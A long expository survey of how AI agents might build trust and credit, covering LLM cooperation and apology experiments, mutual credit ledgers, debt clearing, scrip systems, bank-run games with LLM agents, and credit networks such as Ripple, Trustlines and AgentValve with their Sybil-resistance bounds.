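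In a second experiment, agents could attach compensation to an apology by taking on some of the partner's penalty. After one-sided defections, compensated apologies were followed by mutual cooperation with GPT-5.5 and Gemini but not with Claude or Mistral. The agents themselves chose whether to apologise and offer compensation, so the results don't show that either act caused the cooperation.

No third party saw these interactions, so the study tests direct repair, not reputation. It still suggests a use for records. Gemini's partners defected more than half the time even though Gemini was almost certain to cooperate, and a history of its kept promises might have helped them predict that. To be useful, such a history would need to record what the agent did after apologising, because an apology alone means different things from different models.

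### Group averages and individual behaviour

Developers may want to test a reputation system on simulated agents before opening it to real ones. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They placed language-model agents in the networks that an earlier experiment had used for human participants. In one network, 625 agents each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with about four neighbours and saw those neighbours' moves from the previous round.

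Cooperation levels varied widely across the nine models. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human data, but the match was only rough. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, but averaged 29%, compared with 37% for people.

Individual agents resembled people less. Their cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 among people, and they responded differently to what their neighbours had done. The difference in standard deviation was small in a second network, where some agents had many more neighbours than others. When a fifth of the agents were made to choose at random, some measures came closer to the human data, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's.

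This matters for reputation because a few persistent defectors can do far more harm than the average suggests, and a trial market filled with copies of one model may contain too few such defectors. Vallinder and Hughes also used one model at a time, as did Zhu and colleagues, apart from the attackers they added. Agents in an open market will run many models with different instructions.

### From games to trade

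Agents in these games know the payoffs, and in ALIGN they are also told how much to value the future. A real agent has to estimate how much trade it would lose after a bad review, and its owner may not have told it whether next month's trade matters. The recipient of a donation also knows what it received, while the buyer of a translation may not be able to tell whether it is accurate.

The stakes are small and regular. In ALIGN's donation game, an agent saves 1 unit by refusing to donate, and a single later favour is worth 5. A good record gives the least protection when an agent has a rare chance to cheat on a job worth more than all its future trade, and no agent gets such a chance.

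Each agent in these experiments keeps one name throughout, and its owner cannot restart it under another name, run extra copies or replace the model behind a trusted name. The experiments therefore show how agents use a record that is hard to evade, but they do not test how agents would behave if evading it were easy.

A log of 36 messages also fits easily into a prompt. For larger groups, Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. An agent would then no longer see how the reviewers themselves had behaved, unless the system also retrieved messages about them.

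Most of the evidence on reputation comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. If stronger reasoning continues to make agents follow incentives more closely, newer agents should respond better to a well-designed record and find its gaps faster.

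## Mutual credit: recording and clearing what agents owe each other

A, B and C could complete their week of trade because B went into debt first. Mutual credit is a payment system in which members pay by going into debt to the membership as a whole. A newcomer can therefore buy before it has earned anything, and all balances sum to zero.

### One purchase, entry by entry

Suppose agents A, B and C may each owe up to 10 credits. B pays A 10 for a translation, A pays C 6 for a search, and C pays B 4 for a computation.

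| Entry | A | B | C | Sum | Credits in circulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays A 10 | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A pays C 6 | +4 | −10 | +6 | 0 | 10 |
| C pays B 4 | +4 | −6 | +2 | 0 | 6 |

Each payment lowers the buyer's balance and raises the seller's by the same amount. The last column is the sum of the positive balances. B had no credits when it paid A, so its purchase created ten credits. A's payment only moved credits to C. C's payment destroyed four, because they went to a member in debt.

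After buying the translation, B is at its limit and must sell something before it can buy again, but the buyer doesn't have to be A. *Liquidity-Saving through Obligation-Clearing and Mutual Credit* (Fleischman, Dini and Littera, 2020) explains that a member with a negative balance is responsible to the whole circuit of members, and the circuit is responsible to any member with a positive balance. A can therefore spend its credits with C, even if C has never dealt with B.

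### When a member leaves in debt

Suppose B's owner shuts it down after the last payment, when its balance is −6. A and C still hold 6 credits between them, but no remaining member has to earn those credits back. A has done 10 credits' worth of work and received 6 credits' worth in return, while C has done 6 and received 4. C is therefore 2 short, although it never sold anything to B.

If the ledger freezes B's account, A and C can keep passing the six credits back and forth, and the loss falls on whoever ends up unable to spend them. The operator could instead reduce every positive balance in proportion, cover the loss from a reserve built up from fees, or make B's owner pay. All of these require someone with the authority to decide that B has left permanently.

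The credit limit is the most one identity can take by leaving with its debts unpaid, but an owner with fifty identities could take fifty times as much. Setting every limit to zero would remove the risk but also stop all trade, because nobody could make the first purchase.

### Clearing debts around a loop

Agents may prefer to owe one another directly, so that each loss stays with the creditor who took the risk. They can still reduce these debts by clearing, which means cancelling them against one another. For example, if A owes B 10, B owes C 8 and C owes A 6, they can subtract 6, the smallest debt in the loop, from each debt.

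| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A owes B | 10 | 4 |
| B owes C | 8 | 2 |
| C owes A | 6 | 0 |
| Total debt | 24 | 6 |
| A's net position | −4 | −4 |
| B's net position | +2 | +2 |
| C's net position | +2 | +2 |

Clearing moves no money, but it leaves the agents less exposed to one another. If A vanished after clearing, B would be left with an unpaid claim of 4 instead of 10. To settle the remaining debts, A can pay B 4, and B can pass 2 of that to C.

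A mutual credit ledger would have shown balances of −4 for A and +2 each for B and C from the start, so it clears debts automatically. But it would also spread the risk of A's default over B and C, whereas clearing individual debts leaves that risk with B.

With more agents, loops overlap, and the choice of which to cancel affects how much debt is cleared. Suppose there are seven debts of 1 each: A owes B, B owes C, C owes A, B owes D, D owes A, C owes E, and E owes B. Cancelling the loop A–B–C clears 3 and leaves no other loops to cancel. Cancelling A–B–D and B–C–E instead clears 6 of the 7.

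The general problem is to find the largest possible cancellation. Let Lᵢⱼ be what agent i owes agent j, and xᵢⱼ the part of that debt to cancel. The algorithm chooses the amounts that

maximise Σ xᵢⱼ, subject to 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ Lᵢⱼ and Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = Σⱼ xⱼᵢ for every agent i.

The last condition requires that what each agent owes fall by as much as what others owe it, so its net position stays the same. After the largest possible cancellation, no loops remain. The least money needed to settle the remaining debts is the sum of all net debts, which is 4 in the three-agent example.

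An agent can check that the total it owes and the total it is owed fell by the same amount, so an operator would struggle to steal through clearing. The agent can't easily check whether the operator found the largest cancellation or favoured some participants. The operator also sees who owes what to whom, which the agents' owners may want to keep private. Agents can clear debts only in a common unit, so an hour of computation and a page of translation need agreed prices first.

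### How much clearing saves

Slovenia has cleared debts between companies since 1991, using software called TETRIS. Yugoslavia already had a simpler version, according to an interview with Fleischman, *How credit clearing can change the global monetary system*. Companies send their unpaid invoices to a government agency, which runs the software once a month and charges a percentage of what it clears.

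Fleischman and colleagues report that the system cleared debts worth 7.6% of GDP in 1992, during the recession that followed independence. In 2012, after the financial crisis, 14,000 companies cleared €683 million, or 1.9% of GDP. In 2019, when the economy was growing, 2,700 companies cleared €209 million, about 0.5% of GDP. Companies apparently participate mainly when cash is short. Software could submit its debts automatically, which might keep participation higher.

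The researchers also simulated clearing with every firm taking part. They used a year of invoices between 3,199 firms in Sardex, a mutual credit circuit in Sardinia, and treated the amounts as euro debts left unpaid until the end of each month. Clearing alone cancelled about 25% of the debts' value. Adding mutual credit lines averaging 2% of yearly turnover raised the share that firms could settle without euros to about 50%. Processing each month's roughly 11,500 debts took about seven seconds.

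These percentages probably overstate what a typical market would save. Sardex firms can spend their credits only with one another, so their debts form more loops than usual, and few firms would want to delay every payment until the end of the month. The researchers suggest letting urgent payments go through at once and clearing the rest later. They also argue that clearing could save more than 10% of GDP if at least 40% of a country's companies took part, but that estimate extrapolates from one small circuit. Some of the researchers work for the companies behind TETRIS and Sardex.

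Informal Systems has since improved the software, and Mutual Credit Services is working with it to offer clearing more widely through groups called Clearing Clubs.

### How human systems have fared

Sardex is the best documented mutual credit system. It admits only Sardinian companies, and a manager sets each company's credit line at about 2% of its turnover. Members sign a contract to accept credits for about 10% of their turnover. A member at its limit could therefore clear its debt with about ten weeks of sales if it bought nothing. In 2019, members traded 52 million credits with an average of 10 million in circulation, so each credit changed hands about five times. Fleischman and colleagues estimate that a euro changes hands about once a year.

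They attribute Sardex's stability and its resistance to free riders to the gap between the 2% and the 10%. But the gap only shows that debtors are able to repay. They presumably do repay because the contract binds a company that the manager can find. An AI agent offers no such assurance unless its owner also signs.

Small Swiss companies set up WIR, the earliest modern mutual credit system, in 1934 in response to the Great Depression. WIR has since become a bank, which decides whom to lend to. Michael Linton created the first local exchange trading scheme (LETS) in the early 1980s for individuals instead of companies, and there are now thousands of such schemes. Mutual credit tends to work best locally, where members have social ties. It usually remains a small part of members' business. For example, Sardex accounts for roughly a tenth of its members' trade.

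*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) retells the story of the Capitol Hill babysitting cooperative, a group of parents in Washington who paid each other in coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point many couples wanted to save coupons, so they went out less and looked for more babysitting work. But couples could earn coupons only when others went out, so saving became even harder. A rule requiring couples to go out more often failed. Issuing more coupons worked, because couples with a reserve felt free to spend. Eventually the cooperative issued so many that most couples felt rich, and those who wanted to go out could not find a babysitter.

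All these systems relied on administrators to some extent, and Sardex and WIR relied on them for the hardest decision, how much each member may owe. The cooperative only had to decide how many coupons to issue in total, which is simpler, but it still issued too many at some times and too few at others.

### How much credit is enough

Two agents that do each other favours are the simplest case. Suppose A and B are equally likely to get the next chance to help, and they stop helping whenever one is K favours ahead. The tally can then take 2K + 1 values, from K favours ahead for A to K ahead for B. In the long run each is equally likely, and a favour goes undone only if the agent with the chance to help is already K ahead. The share of favours done is therefore

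2K / (2K + 1),

which is 67% for K = 1 and 91% for K = 5. A higher limit lets more favours happen, but it also lets an agent leave owing more.

Möbius studied tallies of this kind in 2001, and Hauser and Hopenhayn showed in 2008 that two agents can do better than a fixed tally allows. In the best equilibria, a favour earns less credit the further ahead the giver is, and debts shrink during periods without favours. Forgiving debts improves the outcome because neither agent can see whether the other had a chance to do a favour.

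Kash and colleagues analyse larger groups that use scrip, meaning an artificial currency like the babysitting coupons. In each round one agent wants a job done and pays one coin to a randomly chosen volunteer. The buyer gains b and the worker loses c. An agent does best by volunteering until it has some number of coins, k, and then stopping. Another coin is useful only once the agent would otherwise have run out, so it is worth earning if

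c ≤ b × E(γᴶ),

where γ is the discount factor, J is the number of rounds until the agent would run out, and E is the average over possible values of J. For example, if a job costs a tenth of what it is worth and γ = 0.99, an agent will work for a coin that it will need within about 229 rounds.

Adding coins helps at first because more agents can pay. But agents with more coins compete less for work. Each agent then expects to find work easily when it needs to, so it saves fewer coins before it stops volunteering, which reduces competition further. Kash and colleagues prove that the system is most efficient just below a critical average number of coins per agent, and that above this number no agent works for coins. They call this a monetary crash, and advise staying somewhat below the critical number because designers can't know it exactly.

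Mutual credit carries the same risk. An agent that can go ten credits into debt can make ten one-credit purchases before it has to work, just as if it had started with ten coins. A designer who keeps raising credit limits to encourage trade can reach a point where nobody wants to work. This assumes fixed prices. If prices can rise, extra credit causes inflation instead, though Kash and colleagues warn that floating prices bring speculation and other drawbacks.

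### Hoarders, free workers and fake identities

Hoarders keep earning coins far beyond what they will ever spend, as an agent would if its only instruction were to earn as many credits as possible. Their savings are out of circulation, so others run short, as in the cooperative's recession. The remedy is to issue more coins, but if the hoarders later start spending, there may suddenly be too many. While they keep hoarding, they also prevent a crash, because somebody will always work for coins.

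Agents that work for free have the opposite effect. A few of them make everyone better off, but if there are enough, other agents no longer have a reason to earn coins. In one example, each agent can do 1% of the jobs that others request, and the effort of doing a job is a tenth of the job's value. Each agent wants one job done a day and discounts the future by about 5% a year. About 1,150 free workers are enough to make everyone else stop volunteering. The model handles one request at a time, so it ignores limits on how many jobs a free worker could take on. But language models such as GPT-4o Mini, which helped almost regardless of incentives in the gossip experiments, could plausibly have this effect in a market for small jobs.

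Creating Sybil identities is most obviously profitable when newcomers receive coins or a credit line. Kash and colleagues therefore recommend that newcomers start with nothing and that prices fall as the population grows. In mutual credit, a newcomer would have a credit limit of zero until it had done some work, which gives up one of the system's main attractions.

Even then, extra identities help their owner get chosen for work more often. Let r be an agent's chance of earning a coin divided by its chance of wanting to spend one. The share of its requests that it can pay for is

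(r − rᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − rᵏ⁺¹),

or k/(k + 1) when r = 1. An agent that stops at five coins and earns half as often as it wants to spend can pay for 49% of its requests. One fake identity doubles its chance of getting work and raises the figure to 83%. Two more raise it to 98%, after which there is little left to gain. A modest charge for each identity should therefore deter most owners, but it has to come early. Once many agents have fake identities, honest ones get less work and have more reason to create some themselves.

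Kash and colleagues also find that groups that pool their coins usually help everyone. Members who run out can still buy, and the group spends less time competing for work. Much of the benefit comes from letting members in effect go into debt, so the researchers suggest adding a way to borrow, which mutual credit already has.

### Do AI agents invent credit for themselves?

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, an essay from around the turn of 2026, Imas and Krishnan tested whether language-model agents need money. Each agent started with one good and wanted another. It could take one action per round and succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted.

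Barter worked in the smallest groups, but success fell below 50% with 8 to 12 agents. A central planner improved results slightly. When the agents could also give each other IOUs, they made a few more trades, but the approach did not scale. The agents could explain in conversation why a common currency would help, yet none began using IOUs as one. When the researchers set up an exchange with money, where agents posted bids and offers, every agent got what it wanted. The exchange also needed far less negotiation. With eight agents, it received 23 messages and sent 23.

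The essay describes the models only as state of the art, and its text doesn't say how many runs produced each figure, so the percentages are rough. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of money, because the successful version added both a currency and a central exchange. The exchange was also frictionless, and prices stayed fixed.

The planner's poor result is little evidence about planning in general. If each good has exactly one taker, a short program can solve the problem by following the chain of wants until it closes, much like finding loops of debt. The IOU result is more relevant to mutual credit. An IOU from B is useful to C only if C trusts B or expects someone else to accept it, and each agent would have had to form that expectation on its own. A mutual credit ledger gives every member the same unit from the start. The experiment did not test such a ledger, but the result suggests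 that designers will have to supply one.

Krishnan gives a possible explanation in *Homo Agenticus* (2026), a list of lessons from such experiments. Agents prefer to do things themselves instead of trading or negotiating, and prompts alone don't leave behind a ledger that later agents can trust.

### Runs and refusals to wait

Credit also depends on creditors being willing to wait. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models, including two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on problems where impatience can ruin everyone.

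In the debt game, a borrower owes eight creditors one unit each, plus interest. Two of the debts fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a creditor whose debt is due can demand payment or wait. The borrower has 0.2 units of cash, and its other assets start to pay out in round 4. Before then, it can raise money only by selling assets at 70% of their value. If everyone waits, the borrower can pay in full. The borrower defaulted in 29 of 35 games, and 26 of those defaults came before any assets had paid out.

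In the bank game, 15 depositors each decide in every round whether to withdraw. The study's parameters imply that the bank can survive if a little over half its deposits are withdrawn, but it failed in 27 of 35 games. It failed in every game played by four of the seven models and in none played by DeepSeek's model. That model caused a default in all five of its debt games, however, so good behaviour in one financial setting may not carry over to another.

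Fu and colleagues then let agents make promises to stay, which the simulation enforced. The bank or borrower could ask for promises, with or without paying for them, or the creditors could organise a coalition themselves. The table shows how often the bank or borrower survived.

| | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
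| Borrower | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |

Payment helped less than one might expect, partly because promised payments added to what the bank or borrower owed. Early promises seem to matter most. 82% of games succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less.

The researchers chose parameters that made failure likely without coordination, so the failure rates are not forecasts. They ran each game with copies of a single model. Agents that could make promises also received fresher information than those that couldn't, so the promises may not explain the whole improvement. Agents could not break their promises in the simulation, but outside it somebody or something would have to enforce them.

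Members of a mutual credit circuit can't withdraw money, so if they began to doubt that others would accept credits, those with positive balances would rush to spend them and sellers would start refusing them. Debtors would then find it easy to make sales and clear their debts, which would help the circuit recover. But no debtor would need to earn back the credits left behind by defaulters, so everyone would try to avoid being the last to hold them.

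### A proposed ledger for agents

*Verifiable identity is half the story*, by ANP2 Network, describes a credit ledger for AI agents. A requester offers 10 credits for a task, and a neutral verifier checks the result. If the work passes, the ledger takes 10 from the requester, gives 9 to the provider and puts 1 in a treasury, so the changes sum to zero. An issuing agent created all the credits and carries a negative balance equal to the amount in circulation.

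The project says that settlement usually takes under 800 milliseconds and costs nothing per transaction, but it does not report how many agents use the ledger, so it is best treated as a proposal. Agents must also still trust the single operator that runs the ledger, although others can check every change in a signed public log. The project plans to let agents run their own ledgers and settle between them.

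The ledger sets no fixed limit on debt, so each provider decides whether to work for an agent with a negative balance. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, free riders exploited the lack of a limit. Providers on this ledger can work out an agent's debt from the public log, but they have little reason to turn away agents that are deep in debt. A provider that works for an agent that will never repay still receives its 9 credits and can spend them elsewhere, while the loss falls on everyone who holds credits. Providers would have a stronger reason to be careful if each set its own credit line for each customer and bore the loss when that customer defaulted.

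## Credit networks: routing obligations through chains of trust

In a credit network, each participant decides whom to lend to and how much, and bears the loss if a borrower defaults. Strangers can still pay each other if a chain of credit lines connects them. Fugger (2004) proposed this in *Money as IOUs in Social Trust Networks* as an alternative to bank money. Almost everyone accepts a bank's IOU, but only friends accept a person's IOU, and only up to some amount. When a buyer and seller are strangers, a mutual friend can accept the buyer's IOU and issue a new one to the seller.

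### One payment along a chain

Suppose B wants a translation from A that costs 5 units. A doesn't trust B, but A will let C owe it up to 10, and C will let B owe it up to 8. B gives C an IOU for 5, and C gives A an IOU for 5. Later, A buys something from B for 2 and pays through the same chain. The table shows how much each agent can still pay its neighbour.

| | B to C | C to B | C to A | A to C |
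| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B pays A 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A pays B 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Each payment uses up available credit in one direction and adds the same amount in the other, because C can pay B by cancelling part of what B owes C. The total for each link therefore stays fixed at 8 or 10.

After the first payment, C owes the same amount that B owes it. C has gained nothing and now bears the risk that B will disappear, so it may want a fee. Fugger expected some well-connected intermediaries to charge one.

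B can also split a payment across several chains. The most it can pay A in total is the maximum flow between them, which software can calculate quickly. Dandekar, Goel and colleagues proved in *Liquidity in Credit Networks* (2010) that the choice of route does not affect which later payments can go through. On any route, an intermediary's total capacity to pay others stays the same. The proof assumes that intermediaries charge no fees.

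### Why fake identities don't increase the loss

Suppose an attacker controls 10,000 Sybil identities. Honest agent A lets one of them owe it 10, honest agent C lets another owe it 10, and no other honest agent lends to any of them. The attacker's identities give each other credit lines of 1,000. They can still take no more than 20 from the honest agents, for the following reasons:

1. When a fake identity buys from an honest seller, the chain of IOUs starts among the attacker's identities and ends among honest agents. At some link, an honest agent must accept an IOU directly from one of the attacker's identities.
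2. Only A and C do this, and each stops at 10. The credit lines of 1,000 don't help, because they only let the fake identities owe one another more.
3. If the attacker disappears, honest agents still honour their debts to one another, so those debts cancel out when their losses are added up. The only worthless IOUs they hold are the attacker's, which come to at most 20.

The two credit lines form a cut, a set of links whose removal separates the attacker from everyone else. Its capacity is 20 whether the attacker has two identities or 10,000. In a mutual credit system that gave every newcomer a limit of 10, 10,000 identities could take 100,000.

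An attacker that first does honest work can buy more than 20, but the extra is no more than the value of that work. The bound therefore applies to what honest agents give the attacker minus what they get back.

The loss also stays with the agents that misjudged the attacker. If honest agent D sold the attacker something through A, D holds A's IOU, and A must pay D even though A will never recover the money from the attacker. If A can't pay, D bears the loss instead, but the total loss is still 20.

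The loss can still be large under this bound. If A gives a new credit line of 10 to every stranger who asks, each fake identity A accepts raises the capacity of the cut by 10.

### How often payments fail

Small credit lines limit losses but also block honest payments. Dandekar and colleagues studied this trade-off by letting random pairs of participants try to pay each other one unit. In their main model, every link has the same total capacity, c, shared between its two directions. If a single chain of ℓ links connects two participants, the share of payments that succeed in the long run is

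(c / (c + 1))^ℓ.

With one link and c = 2K, this is the formula for two agents that trade favours. With five links, 62% of payments succeed if c = 10, but only 3% if c = 1.

Networks with many alternative routes do much better. The researchers compared them with a central currency, in which everyone trusts one bank without limit and the bank extends the same total amount of credit, C, to n participants. Payments in that system fail with probability

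(n − 1) / (C + n − 1).

The table compares simulated credit networks with what this formula gives for 200 participants. Each link has a capacity of one payment.

| Average links per participant | Failures in credit network | Failures with central currency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22–25% | about 17% |
| 25 | under 10% | about 7% |

Network size made almost no difference to the failure rate if the average number of links per member stayed the same. Dandekar and colleagues also proved that failure rates stay within a constant factor of those with a central currency if everyone has a link to everyone else, or if all links run through one hub. But in a long line or ring, almost all payments fail.

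The model assumes that any two participants are equally likely to pay in either direction. An agent that only buys will use up its credit however well connected it is, so its owner will have to settle its debts with money. The model also treats credit lines as fixed, although agents that set their own might lend much less.

### Ripple, Trustlines and Circles

Fugger's idea became RipplePay in 2005, a service that let people give credit lines to friends, family and associates and pay others through those credit lines. Fugger told Warner (2018) that this work "had stagnated" by 2012, when OpenCoin's developers, who were building a new cryptocurrency, asked to take the project over. OpenCoin began with only its own coin, XRP, and later added credit lines and payments along chains. The company, since renamed Ripple, now sells cross-border payments to banks.

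The credit network on Ripple's blockchain looked quite different from Fugger's web of friends. In *Mind Your Credit*, Moreno-Sanchez, Modi and colleagues (2017) found 181,233 accounts in August 2017, with an average of only about four links each. Most users connected through gateways, businesses that act much like banks. About 68% of the payments that used credit lines passed through at most one intermediary. Dandekar and colleagues' results suggest that this is because people with few links can pay one another reliably only through hubs.

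The hubs brought back the dependence on intermediaries that Fugger had wanted to avoid. Ten gateways could have cut off about 112,000 accounts, which held roughly $42 million in credit. One faulty gateway, PayRoutes, had already left more than 600 users with $4.9 million that they could not move.

Payments along chains can also change who owes an intermediary money. Suppose C holds IOUs from a sound gateway and also has a credit line to a shaky one. Someone else's payment can pass through C and leave it holding the shaky gateway's IOUs instead. Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues found more than $13 million exposed to such unwanted shifts. Credit lines on Ripple had no upper limit by default, so users who kept the default had no bound on their losses.

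Currency conversion created another risk. Some accounts posted offers to exchange currencies and did not update them when market rates changed. In one month of 2017, 84 other accounts made more than $4.5 million by taking these offers. Agents that swap computation for data at posted prices would face the same problem.

Trustlines returned to Fugger's original idea and put it on a blockchain. Niepelt's *Trust and Money* (2017) describes every Trustlines user as a bank that grants credit to friends. *Trustlines Network Whitepaper 2021* (Howitt, Kärki and Fletcher, 2021) argues that this avoids a major obstacle to using cryptocurrencies, the need to have money before making a payment. In Circles, users issue their own money instead of borrowing, under a rule that depends only on the number of participants. Anyone can join Circles, which relies on existing social ties to guard against malicious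 users.

Both systems find payment routes with ordinary software and carry out the transfers with smart contracts. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) later used the same division of work in a design for AI agents.

### Capping total debt

Credit lines limit what B can owe each lender but not what it can owe in total. If twenty agents each let B owe them 10, B can disappear with 200, even if none of them would knowingly have lent to an agent already 190 in debt.

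*Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (Ramseyer, Goel and Mazières, 2020) studies a cap on each participant's total borrowing. The routing software can represent participant B's cap as an imaginary link between B and the rest of the network, with capacity equal to the cap, and send all of B's payments through it. The network's ordinary rules then enforce the cap, and the choice of route still makes no difference to later payments.

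A cap can also cover a group whose members are likely to default together. For AI agents, such a group could be all agents with the same owner or all copies of one model. But the ledger would have to record which agents belong to the group, and an owner who uses Sybil identities will hide this.

Caps need not make payments fail much more often. The network's connectivity can be measured by h, the lowest total link capacity per member between any group of up to half the participants and everyone else. If each participant's net position can vary by no more than about h units, the caps are the only limits that matter. A payment between any two participants then fails with probability at most 2/h, or 10% for h = 20. Without caps, the best known guarantee is also 2/h, but only as an average over all pairs.

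An agent whose links have a total capacity of 100 might therefore give up most of its borrowing power and still make payments reliably. But caps can have odd side effects. In one small example, when two participants open a new credit line, the chance that two others can pay each other falls from 33% to 30%.

Ramseyer and colleagues were mainly interested in networks such as Lightning, which handles Bitcoin payments and replaces trust with deposits. Both parties to a link lock up money, and neither can owe the other more than its share of the deposit. With an enforceable cap, a participant could lock up one sum to cover all its links.

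### Delegated underwriting

Newcomers have no credit lines, so someone has to lend to them first. *Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, 2026) proposes that existing borrowers sponsor newcomers by giving them part of their own borrowing capacity. The initial capacity comes from highly creditworthy accounts called seeds, and every other borrower has exactly one sponsor.

A borrower's budget is the capacity it receives from its sponsor plus any credit it has earned by repaying loans. Its credit limit is that budget minus what it has delegated to others. For example, a seed with a budget of 100 delegates 40 to A, and A delegates 15 to B, which has also earned 3 in credit. B then borrows 10 and defaults.

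The lending protocol first cancels B's earned credit, which absorbs 3 of the loss. It then takes the other 7 from A's delegation to B, which falls from 15 to 8. A has no earned credit to absorb the 7, so the seed's delegation to A falls from 40 to 33, and the seed's budget falls from 100 to 93.

| Credit limit | Seed | A | B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the default | 100 − 40 = 60 | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 + 3 = 18 | 103 |
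| After the default | 93 − 33 = 60 | 33 − 8 = 25 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 93 |

Total credit falls by the unpaid 10. Only B's limit changes, but A can no longer take back the 7 it had delegated. If A had earned credit of 7 or more, that credit would have absorbed the rest of the loss and the seed would have borne nothing. These are losses of borrowing capacity. The lending protocol loses the 10 units of money and charges all borrowers a premium to cover such losses.

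Delegation only moves capacity between accounts, so B can't borrow more by opening more of them. A sponsor can withdraw capacity that isn't in use. While B owed 10, for example, A could have taken back 8 but had to leave 7 to cover the part of the loan that exceeded B's earned credit.

A dishonest borrower might repay small loans to build up credit for a large default. To prevent this, Estevez limits the earned credit from each repayment:

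earned credit gained ≤ protocol premium paid.

If B pays a premium of 2, its credit grows by at most 2, so B can't profit by building up credit and then defaulting. Credit therefore grows slowly. For a borrower with a 2% chance of default, the break-even premium on a loan of 100 is about 2, so it would take about fifty such loans to earn 100 in new credit.

The cap doesn't stop B from borrowing its initial 18 and leaving at once, so A has to judge whether B is honest. Sponsors receive payments for the capacity that a loan ties up, which gives them a reason both to take on borrowers and to choose them carefully. Estevez leaves open what happens if sponsors collude.

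### From Bazaar to AgentValve

The same reasoning can protect buyers who pay upfront. Like lenders, they lose their money if the other party doesn't meet its obligation. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) describes a system for online marketplaces that links two users when they trade successfully. The link's capacity is the total value of their successful trades. Before a buyer pays, Bazaar flags the sale as potentially fraudulent if the maximum flow between buyer and seller is less than the price.

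If the sale goes ahead, Bazaar sets aside the capacity that supports it until the buyer reports back. This stops a seller with a good reputation from taking hundreds of payments before the first complaint arrives. Post and colleagues tested the system on 90 days of records from eBay's UK site, covering over 8 million auctions. It would have flagged more than £164,000 worth of auctions that ended in negative feedback, while rarely affecting honest users. However, the fraudsters in those records had no reason to adapt to Bazaar. The system also depends on the marketplace to run it.

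AgentValve, published in October 2026, replaces the marketplace with a smart contract and is designed for AI agents. Each one-way link shows how much one agent trusts another as a seller. Suppose B wants to pay A 5 and has no link to A, but B trusts C for 12 and C trusts A for 8. Software outside the blockchain finds the route through C, and the contract checks it, pays A immediately and reserves 5 on both links. The table shows the capacity available before the payment, while it is pending and after each kind of feedback.

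| | B to C | C to A | B to A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the payment | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Awaiting feedback | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| B is satisfied | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| B is neutral or doesn't respond | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| B complains | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The reservation prevents two payments from relying on the same capacity. At any moment, the honest agents' pending payments to an attacker, plus any further payments the contract would allow, can't exceed the capacity of the cut.

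A malicious buyer can abuse this rule by complaining about good work, which permanently removes capacity between honest agents. AgentValve limits the damage by making the attacker pay for access. An attacker's route into the honest part of the network has to start with a link to an honest agent, and it gets such a link only by paying that agent and reporting satisfaction. Each false complaint also uses up capacity on that first link. If a route can have at most H_max links, each unit of access can destroy at most H_max − 1 units elsewhere, so

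honest capacity destroyed ≤ (H_max − 1) × amount the attacker has paid honest agents.

With H_max = 10, an attacker that has paid honest agents 100 can destroy up to 900 units of capacity. The attacker may have received useful services or a refund for that payment, so the attack could cost it much less than 100.

Some buyers' first payments use a simpler route with its own limit, which also satisfies this bound.

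### AgentValve's tests

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on artificial networks and on one derived from Ethereum. The Ethereum network had 1,055 owners of registered agents and 1,628 links based on payments between them from January to August 2026.

When the researchers added up to 10,000 Sybil identities behind a cut of fixed capacity, the amount at risk stayed at that capacity. Two simpler policies, based on the number or value of positive reports, put 10,000 times as much at risk. The result confirms that the software follows the proof, but it doesn't show how large the cut would become in a real market.

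In artificial networks, false complaints destroyed as much capacity as theory allows, which was 15 units per unit paid when routes could have 16 links. In the Ethereum network, the average peaked at 3.6. But that network relied so heavily on a few links that removing five of its 1,628 disconnected 30% of the pairs that could previously reach each other. A limit on destroyed capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many payments an attacker can block.

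Many honest payments failed even without an attack. In a test of a typical payment between each of 100 connected pairs sampled from the Ethereum network, 44 pairs had no combination of routes with enough capacity. Fifty payments succeeded when each could use up to eight paths of at most ten links, but only 13 succeeded when each was limited to a single path of at most two links. Since under 2% of all possible pairs were connected, a payment between two random owners would succeed only about 1% of the time. Grants to newcomers, which this network did not include, should raise that figure.

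The results were much better in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each. With two paths of up to eight links, 99% of payments went through. AgentValve could therefore work well in a dense market, but a young market may have trouble becoming dense if most payments fail. Allowing longer routes helps, but it also lets false complaints do more damage.

A payment over one direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in Ethereum fees, roughly three times as much as an ordinary token transfer. Direct payments should be common, because 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between pairs that had dealt with each other before. A payment over a single path of eight links costs about $0.11 to $0.56. Feedback adds $0.01 to $0.07. These fees are small for a $50 report but far too high for a one-cent search.

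Malicious buyers can also tie up capacity without destroying it by making a payment, withholding feedback until the deadline, and then repeating the process. Shorter routes reduce the problem, but Zhang and colleagues leave a full solution to future work.

### Where the first trust comes from

Fugger's network starts with friendships, which AI agents don't have. The agents' owners could set the first credit lines, but two owners who know each other well enough to do this may not need much help from software. Ripple used gateways in place of friendships, and Lightning uses deposits. Estevez assumes creditworthy seeds exist. Bazaar starts from past trades, so it needs some other way to admit users who have none.

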